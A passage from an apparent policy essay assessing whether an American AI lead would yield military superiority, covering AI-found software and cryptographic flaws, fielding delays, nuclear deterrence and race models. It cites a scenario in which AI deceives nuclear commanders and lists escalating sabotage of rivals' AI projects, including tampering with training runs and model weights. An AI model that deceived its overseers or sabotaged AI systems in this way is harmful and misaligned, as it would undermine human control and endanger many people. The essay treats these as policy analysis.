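Loss also doesn't measure what models gain from the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which they learn to solve problems and write code. Kaplan (2026) makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also publishes Anthropic's own loss curve. According to IT之家, his examples are OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had almost the same loss (0.904 and 0.902) but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index. A follower could therefore narrow the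 gap a lot without its loss changing much.

OpenAI thinks AI could bring rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. It doubts that work on alignment and monitoring will move fast enough for developers to take full advantage of that speed, and it wants them to agree not to cross certain limits until they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan also wants to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. If American developers keep to such limits, their lead will compound more slowly than people who predict a lasting advantage assume.

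## How would a lead in AI become military superiority?

A lead in AI helps an army only if the army can use it to do something its enemy can't. In his June essay, Amodei imagines a data centre with 100 million AI geniuses, and assigns ten million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence. Aschenbrenner adds hacking and factories run by robots. Some of these uses depend on the physical world much more than others. A hacking program can be used on the day its developers finish it, while a new missile needs test ranges, a production line and trained crews. A nine-month lead could therefore help a lot with one use and not at all with another.

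### Hacking

The best evidence is for cyber operations. Goldstein (2026) writes in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic released in April 2026, could find more than ten thousand flaws in networks that people believed were highly secure. He also cites June reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs America's electronic spying, to work on offensive operations. If those reports are right, the NSA had the developer's help with these operations within about two months of the model's release.

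Being first let the United States repair flaws in its own software before rivals had a similar tool, and use flaws to break into rivals' software. These two advantages conflict because both sides run much of the same software. Once the makers of Firefox repair a flaw, the NSA can't use it against anyone who installs the update, and if the NSA keeps a flaw secret, Chinese hackers may find it later. Restricting access to the model raises the same problem. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, which shut out Chinese hackers but also the people who defend allied networks.

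The head start was also short. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that on 1 September, about five months after Mythos Preview, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) describes an August letter whose signatories urged organisations to use the "defenders' window" before AI-assisted attacks become more frequent and complicated. The best Chinese models trail by months, so the window is probably months long too.

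Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model like Mythos Preview, the Communist Party could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. Jeffrey Ding, writing in ChinAI, sees some validity in this, because Chinese regulations require certain companies to report software flaws to the government, though it is unclear which ones. He doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders, and notes that Mythos Preview also showed how well protected many of Firefox's systems already were.

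Finding flaws falls far short of the hacking Aschenbrenner forecasts, which would shut down whole armed forces. An hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's army used, but Russia still failed to take Kyiv. A far better AI hacker might do far more damage, but it would still have to reach systems that armies keep off the internet and disable them for long enough that troops could take advantage.

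### Codebreaking

AI has also begun to find weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that its researchers found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other is a new attack on a cut-down version of AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's stored data and internet traffic. Neither attack affects any system in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK result is easy to check because anyone with the code can run the attack and break a weaker version of the scheme within hours.

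On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, kept their methods secret and saw no immediate threat to the public. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. According to the Financial Times, the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

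Being first could matter more in codebreaking than in ordinary hacking. A spy agency can record encrypted messages for years and read them all once it can break the encryption, and its victims may never find out. It can keep reading new messages until they change their encryption, which takes a long time. In 2022, the White House set 2035 as its target for moving federal systems to encryption that quantum computers can't break. So a country that breaks the encryption only a few months before its rival might be able to read the rival's messages for years.

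Whoever finds the weaknesses first can also start protecting itself early. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government before telling the public, and on 2 December the NSA urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer standards, which the weaknesses don't affect. If a Chinese laboratory had found the weaknesses first and told only Beijing, those networks would have had no warning. This is the best argument for being first on any of the six routes. But two companies found weaknesses independently, so a Chinese developer may not be far behind, and its researchers now know that such weaknesses exist.

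### Intelligence, planning, drones, research and factories

Analysts were using AI before today's models existed. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an American army corps, using software from the Pentagon's Project Maven, could handle targets in exercises about as efficiently as the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war. The corps used about 20 people for this work, while the earlier cell had more than 2,000. That is a large saving in labour, but it doesn't show that AI can find things good analysts would miss. Aschenbrenner's claim that AI could locate the quietest submarines is still a forecast.

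Planning is harder to assess. A general has to guess where the enemy is and whether his own units will do as he expects. Machines have long beaten people at chess and Go, where both players can see the whole board and the rules don't change. The most useful evidence would come from exercises in which officers with AI repeatedly beat equally good officers without it. Hegseth's Agent Network project aims to build AI planning tools, but its announcement doesn't show that they work.

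In Ukraine, both sides have used AI to steer some drones over the last stretch to the target, after jamming cuts the pilot's link. The next step is a swarm that coordinates itself. Anthropic reports that the Chinese army is buying DeepSeek models to build such swarms, but the purchases are better evidence of what the army wants than of what its drones can do. Ding thinks people have overhyped AI in drones. A slightly better model also won't make up for having a tenth as many drones, and China makes most of the world's small ones.

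AI has made the most progress in research where a computer can check the answer, as in the attacks on HAWK and AES. Attacks on encryption are arguably weapons research already. Anthropic expects AI to shorten research in semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials as well. Engineers, however, have to build an engine or a warhead to see whether it withstands heat, vibration and enemy action. Simulation can replace some of those tests, but nobody knows how many.

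Automated production is the route most dependent on forecasts, and potentially the most powerful. Aschenbrenner imagines robots building more robots until the leader has millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Electricity is a precedent. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914, and four years later its factories, helped by cheap electric power, were producing 30,000 a year. Ding and Dafoe (2021) complain in *Engines of Power* that scholars of military AI rarely discuss this route. A lead in models may also help America least here, because China leads in industrial robots and could gain more from a good model in its factories than America would from a slightly better one.

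### How 18 months could become 15 years, or less than nothing

If AI makes weapons research ten times as fast, a country 18 months ahead will have designs that would normally have taken another 15 years (18 × 10 = 180 months). Aschenbrenner relies on this arithmetic when he treats a lead of a few years as decisive.

Designs don't win battles, however. Suppose the leader invents a new capability today and needs D1 months to field it, meaning to build it in useful numbers and train people to use it. The rival invents the same thing L months later and needs D2 months to field it. The leader has it in service after D1 months, the rival after L + D2. The leader's advantage in the field therefore lasts

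L + D2 − D1 months.

| | L | D1 (leader) | D2 (rival) | Advantage in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides equally slow | 18 | 36 | 36 | 18 months |
| Leader slower | 18 | 36 | 12 | −6 months |
| Rival slower | 18 | 36 | 48 | 30 months |
| Software that both sides can install at once | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 months |

In the second row, the rival fields the capability first, despite inventing it a year and a half later. Faster research makes this worse for the leader. If research stays ten times as fast and neither side shortens its delays, the rival's forces will stay six months ahead, which is equivalent to five years of ordinary progress. In the first row, the leader waits three years to field the capability but keeps its whole advantage, so a delay shrinks the lead only if it is longer than the rival's.

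The United States has a poor record of fielding large weapons quickly. Lockheed Martin won the contract to develop the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the Marine Corps declared its first squadron ready for combat in 2015. Hegseth's strategy is meant to cut such delays. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* (2026) traces it to a single premise, that the side which learns and fields fastest wins. China is also trying to move quickly. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy* says that the Chinese government reviews AI models before their public release to streamline their deployment.

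Amodei assumed in 2025 that China could put more talent and money into military AI than America would. If he is right, D2 is smaller than D1, and a lead in models is worth less than it looks. Ding thinks he is wrong. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, and in a forthcoming paper Ding finds that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff efficiently between industry and the military. These findings support the case for seeking a lead, although Ding is one of the main critics of that case. His evidence is strongest for software and applies less to drones and ships, which China builds in much larger numbers than the United States does.

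Cutting D1 by six months adds as much to the advantage as lengthening L by six months, and Washington can cut D1 without stopping any smuggling. That is a good reason to take seriously the national strategy for spreading AI that takes up most of RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*.

### Weeks or decades?

Anthropic says that when a model learns to find software flaws, pick targets or coordinate a swarm, the government that controls it can field the new ability in "weeks, not years". Ding traced this claim to a discussion of Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks. But the armies there are adapting cheap drones that they already fly every day, under pressure from an enemy who is doing the same. A peacetime force that has to buy its drones first will take longer.

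Ding's own evidence comes from the history of electricity, which he studied with Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford. They class both electricity and AI as general-purpose technologies. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and brings its full benefits only after people redesign other things around it. Factories that only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. In America, that didn't happen on a large scale until the 1920s, about four decades after the main inventions.

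Armed forces have also been slow to adopt new technology. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had radio by 1900, but the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy took about 15 years to integrate radio, partly because captains didn't want people on shore giving them orders at sea. Ding and Dafoe, counting from the AI breakthroughs of the early 2010s, estimate that AI's most important military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s.

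That date deserves less weight than the history behind it. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that they rely on a single case and that countries may now adopt technologies faster. Their date also marks when a technology has spread through most of a military, and a single application can matter much sooner. British radio intelligence helped defeat German submarines in the First World War, when many other military uses of electricity were still decades away. AI codebreaking could likewise matter long before many other military uses of AI.

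There are good reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. An army can install a new model on computers it already owns, without rewiring its buildings. AI can also do some of the reorganising itself, and Ding concedes that recursive self-improvement might speed up adoption. But he points to an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. They had to redesign their jobs around supervising AI, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up its mistakes. Ding asks how much longer such changes would take across an entire military. It's a fair question, but the engineers soon had AI do much of the cleanup, and today's models are better.

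A military can have access to AI without having adopted it. Ding and Dafoe wouldn't consider a military electrified just because it had bought one dynamo, and giving three million staff a chatbot through GenAI.mil may be a similarly small step. The larger gains would come from changing how units fight, which officers may resist for the same reasons naval captains once resisted radio.

Slow adoption doesn't necessarily help the country that is behind. Russia's army sponsored electrical research and trained its own specialists before the First World War, but the country had few electrical engineers and no leading electrical companies. At Tannenberg in 1914 the Germans learned of Russian marching orders from poorly protected radio messages, and captured 100,000 men. Russia had nearly kept up with Britain in submarines, which required a much narrower set of skills. Ding and Dafoe conclude that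 AI will favour militaries that can draw on a broad base of engineers over those with a few star researchers. If so, America's advantage may depend less on having the best model than its AI companies tend to suggest.

### Swordsmen and the Gulf War

A Chinese cybersecurity analyst made a comparison similar to Amodei's image of medieval swordsmen facing marines. After the release of Mythos Preview, the analyst said that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a Gatling gun.

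Amodei's comparison is extreme as a description of being three years behind. The Middle Ages ended roughly 440 years before the Second World War, so each of the three years would have to bring nearly 150 years of normal progress. At the tenfold rate that Aschenbrenner suggests, three years would bring 30 years of progress, and an army that far behind would still have tanks, though old ones. The comparison makes more sense for a country with no powerful AI at all, a case Amodei also mentions, but China is unlikely to be in that position.

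Thirty years is close to the gap Aschenbrenner sees in the Gulf War of 1991, so his analogy fits his own numbers better. The coalition roughly matched Iraq in troops and tanks, so he concludes that better technology made the difference. Biddle (1996) disagrees in *Victory Misunderstood*. The two US Marine divisions fought mostly in tanks from the 1960s, without the heat-sensing sights of the Army's newer ones, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. Not all the Iraqis gave up, either, since at least 600 of their tanks fought back.

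Biddle's explanation is that the coalition's technology let skilled troops punish Iraqi mistakes. At a place on the map called 73 Easting, an American armoured regiment destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and lost one to enemy fire. The Iraqis had parked behind piles of loose sand, which didn't stop shells and showed the Americans where to aim. Their outposts also failed to warn them that an attack was coming. Researchers later rebuilt the battle in a computer simulation and refought it with one or two things changed:

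| What changed | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly | 5 |
| Iraqis receive a warning | About 2 |
| Iraqis do both | Almost 50 |
| Americans lose their heat-sensing sights and control of the air | 40 |
| Americans advance in a straggling formation | More than 25 |

When the Iraqis made neither mistake, the Americans lost over 70 percent of their vehicles even with all their technology. This weakens the claim that a 30-year lead wins by itself. But the second and third rows support Aschenbrenner's argument, because an army with much worse equipment had to avoid both mistakes to have a chance, and few armies are skilled enough to do that. China's hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so nobody can be sure how many mistakes it would make.

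These simulations cover one battle, and Biddle allows that future weapons could change the pattern. AI might do so by supplying both of his factors, skill and technology. If it can train crews, warn commanders and spot the enemy's errors, the country that leads in AI could gain on both, but the country that is behind could too. A fairly good model might be enough for a commander to know to post lookouts and dig in his tanks, and if so, AI could prevent the mistakes that made 1991 so one-sided.

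Even overwhelming technological superiority often fails to decide limited wars, in which a government fights for a particular goal and limits the money and lives it will commit. The United States had better weapons than the Taliban in every category for 20 years, but the Taliban returned to power in 2021. Advocates can answer that robots would make wars easier to sustain by reducing spending and American deaths, and that defending Taiwan would be a different kind of war. Better sensors and missiles can help sink an invasion fleet, though they mostly can't help occupy a hostile country. But China's leaders may care more about Taiwan than American voters do, and may accept losses that the US government would not.

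## Could the pursuit of a lead provoke an attack or a nuclear crisis?

Better weapons would not let the United States dictate terms to China as long as China could destroy American cities in retaliation. The Pentagon estimates that China had about 600 nuclear warheads in 2024. Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat its enemy's army to do much harm to the enemy's population, so the side with more soldiers and factories had a large advantage. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, uses North Korea to show how nuclear weapons changed this. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but no major power can safely invade it, and the United States has failed to make it stop developing nuclear weapons.

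Fearon compares a war between non-nuclear powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. China could be losing a conventional war over Taiwan and still raise that risk. So a lead in AI would let the United States dominate China only if the lead removed China's second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. An attempt to remove that capability, or even the fear of one, could start the war that the lead is supposed to prevent.

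### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Nuclear weapons are usually hardest to find when they are on submarines. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes a scenario in which undersea sensing advances at ten times the normal rate, making a century's progress between 2030 and 2040. The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. In this scenario, before the last one went on its first patrol, undersea sensing would be 50 years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

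The tenfold rate is an assumption, and the evidence for it is more modest. Researchers are using AI to pick out a submarine's faint magnetic signal from background noise and to combine several kinds of signal. AI also shows some promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which could make very sensitive magnetic sensors practical at sea, but Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough. The range of such sensors is limited because a submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of the distance. Doubling the range requires a sensor eight times as sensitive.

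If submarines became easy to detect at sea, navies could also move them to inland lakes. Fearon passes on a suggestion that America could use Lake Superior, Russia Lake Baikal and China Qinghai Lake, where enemy ships couldn't reach them. This would probably help China least, because Qinghai Lake is only about 30 metres deep.

On land, the attacker has to find missiles on trucks that keep moving. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI might be able to locate all of them. It would have to combine satellite images, radar and intercepted radio signals, and tell real launchers from decoys. Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which Fearon draws on, argues that the defender can make this problem as hard as it likes by adding decoys, and that even a quantum computer might not be able to solve it.

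An AI that can't solve the problem exactly might still guess well enough to find most of the launchers, but finding most of them would not be enough. Suppose there are 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the probability that none survives is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. In practice the failures would probably not be independent, and one wrong assumption about decoys could leave dozens of launchers intact. The attacker also can't rehearse against the real arsenal, so it would have to rely on its AI's untested estimate.

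A state could also try to disable the systems that warn of an attack and carry the order to fire. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI deceiving commanders so elaborately that they no longer know what is happening. Fearon replies that a cyberattack on communications would have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. He expects states to isolate their nuclear systems more thoroughly and to combine encryption with printed tables of random codes. Encryption looks like a weaker safeguard now that AI has begun to find flaws in cryptography. But no AI can break a truly random code that is as long as the message if its users keep it secret and use it only once.

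Cyberattacks on these systems could be dangerous even if they could never disarm a country. Hackers spying on a command network look much like hackers preparing to disable it, and a government that discovers them during a crisis may respond before it knows their purpose.

Missile defence would be most useful to a state that struck first, because it would then have to stop only the weapons that survived the strike. Even a few would be hard to stop completely. If five warheads survive and the defence has an 80 percent chance of stopping each, at least one gets through about two times in three. A state facing such a defence can add decoys, build missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver warheads without missiles. Fearon thinks that American missile defence helped push Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that carries a nuclear warhead over long distances. He adds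 that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's country in advance.

Nuclear powers can adapt their arsenals, and I find no technical argument here that a well-prepared one would be helpless. But adapting takes time, and a new sensor might be ready years before the submarines that can evade it. Some adaptations are also dangerous. A missile that needs no contact after launch is safe from hackers, but nobody can call it back. If China hid a nuclear device in an American port and the United States found it, the discovery alone could start a war.

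Fearon doubts that a government would calmly plan a first strike, even with better odds of success. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, adds that leaders act on what they believe AI can do. If China believed that the United States could find its submarines, it might respond years before the United States could actually do so.

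### Why a weakening state might attack

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so there should usually be a peaceful deal that both would prefer. In 1995 Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, summarises two of the reasons. The sides may disagree about who would win, or they may not trust each other to keep the deal. Trust is especially difficult when power is shifting, because the rising state can promise to be generous later but nothing will force it to keep its word once it is stronger. The political scientist Robert Powell developed this idea in the 2000s and showed that the danger comes from large, rapid shifts.

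Suppose that two states compete for a prize worth 1 per period for four periods, and that a war would settle who gets it for all four. The declining state has a 0.5 chance of winning a war now but only a 0.1 chance later, and war costs it 0.1. Attacking now is worth

0.5 × 4 − 0.1 = 1.9.

To keep the peace, the rising state can offer at most the whole prize in the first period, which is worth 1. For the remaining three periods, the declining state can count only on what it could win by fighting later, which is 0.1 × 3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to the declining state, which is less than it expects from attacking now, so it attacks.

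If war would inflict losses of 2 on the declining state, as it might when the rising state can retaliate with nuclear weapons, attacking is worth 0.5 × 4 − 2 = 0. Any concession in the first period is better than that, so the declining state waits. With these odds, the rising state can prevent an attack by making concessions whenever the declining state's losses from war would exceed 1.

History fits this pattern fairly well. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, but let China test a bomb in 1964. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

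But nuclear retaliation may not deter a state that expects to be subjugated if it waits. Suppose a state loses an additional 3 if it is defeated in a war or falls too far behind in peacetime. Attacking now is then worth 0 − 0.5 × 3 = −1.5, because the declining state still has an even chance of winning. Waiting is worth at most 1 − 3 = −2, so the state attacks, even though war itself still brings a loss of 2. It therefore matters a great deal whether China thinks an American lead would threaten its government's survival.

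IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists the premises of the case for expecting an attack, the first being that China believes it would be nearly disempowered if only the United States had artificial superintelligence (ASI). China would have much less to fear if its own AI stayed almost as capable. Pruet and colleagues likewise argue that a state that is behind has little reason to attack if the benefits of AI arrive gradually, and much more if they arrive suddenly and decisively. A preventive attack therefore makes the most sense under the conditions some advocates predict, in which the leader gains an overwhelming advantage within months.

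### Sabotage instead of war

The worked example omits the options between going to war and waiting. In March 2025 Hendrycks and two colleagues proposed that states would sabotage rivals' AI projects, and called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. One of them, Eric Schmidt, had chaired the commission that urged the United States in 2021 to stay ahead in AI. The three still want the country to compete, for example by making its own advanced chips, but they oppose a Manhattan Project to monopolise superintelligence.

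They argue that a state that builds superintelligence threatens the others whether or not it can control it. If it can, it may dominate them. If it can't, the AI may endanger everyone. Rivals will therefore disable a threatening project before it succeeds, and a state that expects this has less reason to start one. Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists, and describe steps by which a rival could escalate:

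1. Spies read an AI developer's messages and monitor its staff and buildings.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage a training run, tamper with the model's weights or make chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, or delete code.
4. Armed forces attack data centres or the power plants that supply them.
5. The conflict spreads to many data centres, or to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

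The first two steps cost less than a war. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so developers may mistake sabotage for an ordinary bug. An underground data centre would help defend against the later steps, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that it would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Saboteurs could also interfere during construction.

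Adding sabotage to the worked example shows how a state could sensibly choose it despite a real risk of war. Suppose, using invented numbers, that war reduces a state's payoff by 2 and that each state's peacetime share of the prize matches its odds of winning a war. Without sabotage, the declining state gets 0.5 in the first period and 0.1 in each of the other three, for a total of 0.8. Sabotage that delays the rival by one period reduces the declining state's payoff by 0.1, but the state then gets 0.5 twice and 0.1 twice, for a net total of 1.1. War is worth 0, so sabotage is the best choice as long as the chance that it leads to war is below 25 percent.

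### Would the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

A state has to know what its rival is building before it can decide whether to sabotage the project. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that chips and data centres, the easiest things to count, are unreliable signs of progress. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a nationwide cloud service and mistake it for a push towards superintelligence. It might also miss a better algorithm, as it did with DeepSeek's R1. Spying creates another problem, because an agent who can measure a laboratory's progress can probably steal its work too.

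Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections. David Abecassis, another critic, worries that self-improving AI might reach superintelligence in days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years. The evidence so far supports their view, since METR found that progress had roughly doubled in speed, and that pace would still leave rivals time to notice.

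It is harder to say what they should look for. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the red line at a large fleet of AIs designing the next generation without human help. That line was clearer in 2025 than it is now, because AI already does much of the work at leading laboratories and there may be no obvious day on which it starts working without humans.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that red lines don't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But China loses little by staying well away from that line. An AI developer, by contrast, benefits from every step towards full automation, so it has a strong incentive to go as close to a red line as it can.

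Dispersing the work would make sabotage harder. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), RAND's response to the strategy, appeared in the same month as the strategy itself. One of its objections, as Mazarr later restated it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, was that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

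Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily. That may be true of the biggest, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed few enough chips for a government to spread across several sites. Hackers might still reach the dispersed chips, or attack the supply of new ones, so dispersal weakens the case for missile strikes more than the case for MAIM as a whole.

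The more serious objection is that MAIM could lead to escalation. Nuclear deterrence worked because each side could retaliate after an attack, so neither had a good reason to attack first, whereas under MAIM both sides prepare to do so. Rehman and colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with growing paranoia and may start a war over ambiguous evidence. They also doubted that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a state that stops its own AI programme loses roughly what it would lose to sabotage.

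Hendrycks and Khoja regard a bid for total dominance as the real aggression and sabotage as self-defence. They argue that even a determined state would have to spend money on protection and might choose less alarming methods. In their view, small attacks would also warn it to stop before anyone used missiles.

This last point conflicts with another of their claims, that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. An attack that looks like a software bug can delay a project, but it can't serve as a warning unless the victim recognises it as an attack. Recognising it also gives the victim a reason to retaliate, so the attacks that work best as warnings are also more likely to start a war.

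### Protecting AI projects or leaving them exposed

Mazarr doubts that superintelligence will arrive as a single event. He expects many small advances, stronger in some fields than others, so neither side would face a moment when it must strike or surrender. So far, he writes, neither Washington nor Beijing seems to believe such a moment is coming. He proposes that both formally promise not to attack the other's AI projects. Since neither would fully trust the promise, each should also disperse and defend its AI infrastructure, improve its intelligence and avoid falling far behind.

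In April 2026, RAND published a similar strategy, "AGI Rideout", by Frelinger and Mueller. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient, so that an attack would achieve less, and to develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. They draw on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, and aim to keep future leaders' options open without slowing AI down.

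Protection has drawbacks, some of which Mueller describes in his chapter of the earlier collection. The defender pays most of the cost in advance and has to protect chip plants, power lines, software and people, while the attacker needs to find only one weak point. Threatening retaliation may be cheaper, since the United States already pays for armed forces to deter China, but the threat works poorly against sabotage that nobody can trace.

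The two camps disagree most sharply about hardening data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to avoid heavy fortification, because a rival may see it as preparation for a bid for dominance. They compare this to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable. Frelinger and Mueller would rather make data centres less vulnerable.

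Better computer security seems worth having under either view, since it also keeps criminals from stealing dangerous models. But it removes the easiest forms of sabotage. If Chinese hackers could no longer steal American models or disrupt their training, China would have to choose between accepting the American lead and using force. If both sides had secure nuclear forces and China did not fear subjugation, it would probably accept the lead. Better security is therefore safer when the United States is not also threatening to use its lead against the Chinese government.

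### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Another RAND study, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), works out when the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither betrays than if both do.

In their model, two countries each choose between careful development and fast development. The first to build AGI receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one goes fast, the careful country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. When either country goes fast, both pay a cost c, which stands for dangers such as losing control of AI or a conflict between great powers. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

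(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country gains by going fast while its rival is careful. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. The gain is then 0.25 × 8 = 2. The table gives one country's expected payoff at two levels of shared loss.

| Shared cost | This country's choice | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Careful | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | Fast | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | Careful | 6 | 1 |
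| 3 | Fast | 5 | 3 |

When the shared cost is 1, each country scores higher by going fast, whatever its rival does. Both therefore go fast and score 5, instead of the 6 they would get if both stayed careful. When the cost is 3, a country does best by matching its rival, so both can stay careful, but only if each trusts the other to do so. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the two governments would need ways to verify each other's behavior.

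A larger payoff for coming second would also weaken the incentive to go fast. If the winner shared enough to raise B from 2 to 7, the gain from going fast would fall to 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, and a shared cost of 1 would be enough to make mutual care stable. This supports Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's idea of offering rivals a share of the benefits. But the winner would have to keep that promise after becoming much stronger, and Fearon and Powell think rivals have reason to doubt such promises.

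Abraham and colleagues also examine a race with many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in each round, and careful development is more beneficial in the meantime, countries have more to lose by breaking an agreement. Cooperation therefore gets harder as AGI gets closer. Countries that wait for clearer evidence that AGI is near may end up negotiating when an agreement is least stable.

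The model simplifies by assuming that both countries have the same payoffs and beliefs, exactly one of them builds AGI, and neither can attack the other. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds sabotage and finds that, in a single round, both countries choose it even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Decisive new weapons and the option of a pre-emptive strike make the situation less stable, although growing risks from accidents and misuse could make cooperation more attractive. Neither study shows what China or America will do, but together they suggest that promises of restraint are not enough while each side still gains by breaking them.

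### What advocates of a lead say about escalation

Aschenbrenner faces the problem most directly, but he would offer noninterference only once America was sure to win. In the worked example, the declining state attacks in the first period, while its odds are still good, so reassurance has to come before that state is sure to lose.

Amodei argues that a wide gap is safer than an even race. The RAND model partly supports him. If China is so far behind that going faster would hardly improve its chance of being first, it has less reason to race but more reason to sabotage the leader. A wide gap could therefore make both AI programmes less reckless while making an attack on the leader's programme more likely.

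Advocates could make a better argument from China's behaviour. America already has the best models, and Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders may be content to follow closely, copy what works and put it to use faster. If so, attacking American laboratories would destroy the research China hoped to copy. Open attacks would also risk war with a nuclear power. These are good reasons to think a lead of a few months is not especially provocative.

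China would have less reason to tolerate the lead that Anthropic wants. If the United States stopped China from distilling American models, enforced its chip controls and pulled 24 months ahead, China could no longer follow closely and would gain less from leaving the American laboratories intact. Anthropic hopes for peaceful relations, but neither of its scenarios for 2028 centers on a Chinese attempt to stop American developers by force. The White House's Action Plan and Hegseth's strategy aim to extend America's advantage but do not explain how to reassure a rival that fears it.

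Peter Wildeford writes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that if China threatened to strike American AI infrastructure, the United States could either keep racing and risk war or negotiate a slower pace for both countries. He thinks conceding some AI development would be better than a war with China. Advocates of a lead need to say whether they agree, and how America should respond to sabotage it can't trace.

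The United States might also attack. CNAS has recommended exercises on when America should intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and a country that had built its whole strategy around staying ahead might find it hard to accept losing its lead. Most of the figures that advocates give for the lead are minimums or targets, not estimates of how large a lead would be too dangerous to pursue.

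## Would superiority change how authoritarian states are governed?

A lead in AI could protect Taiwan for decades without changing how China is governed. To protect Taiwan, the United States has to persuade China's leaders not to attack, but changing how China is governed would require making those leaders give up power at home or helping others take it from them.

Advocates who want political change rely on threats, inducements and free information. Amodei's 2024 plan combined all three, but each works differently and has different evidence behind it.

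### Four years with the only atomic bombs

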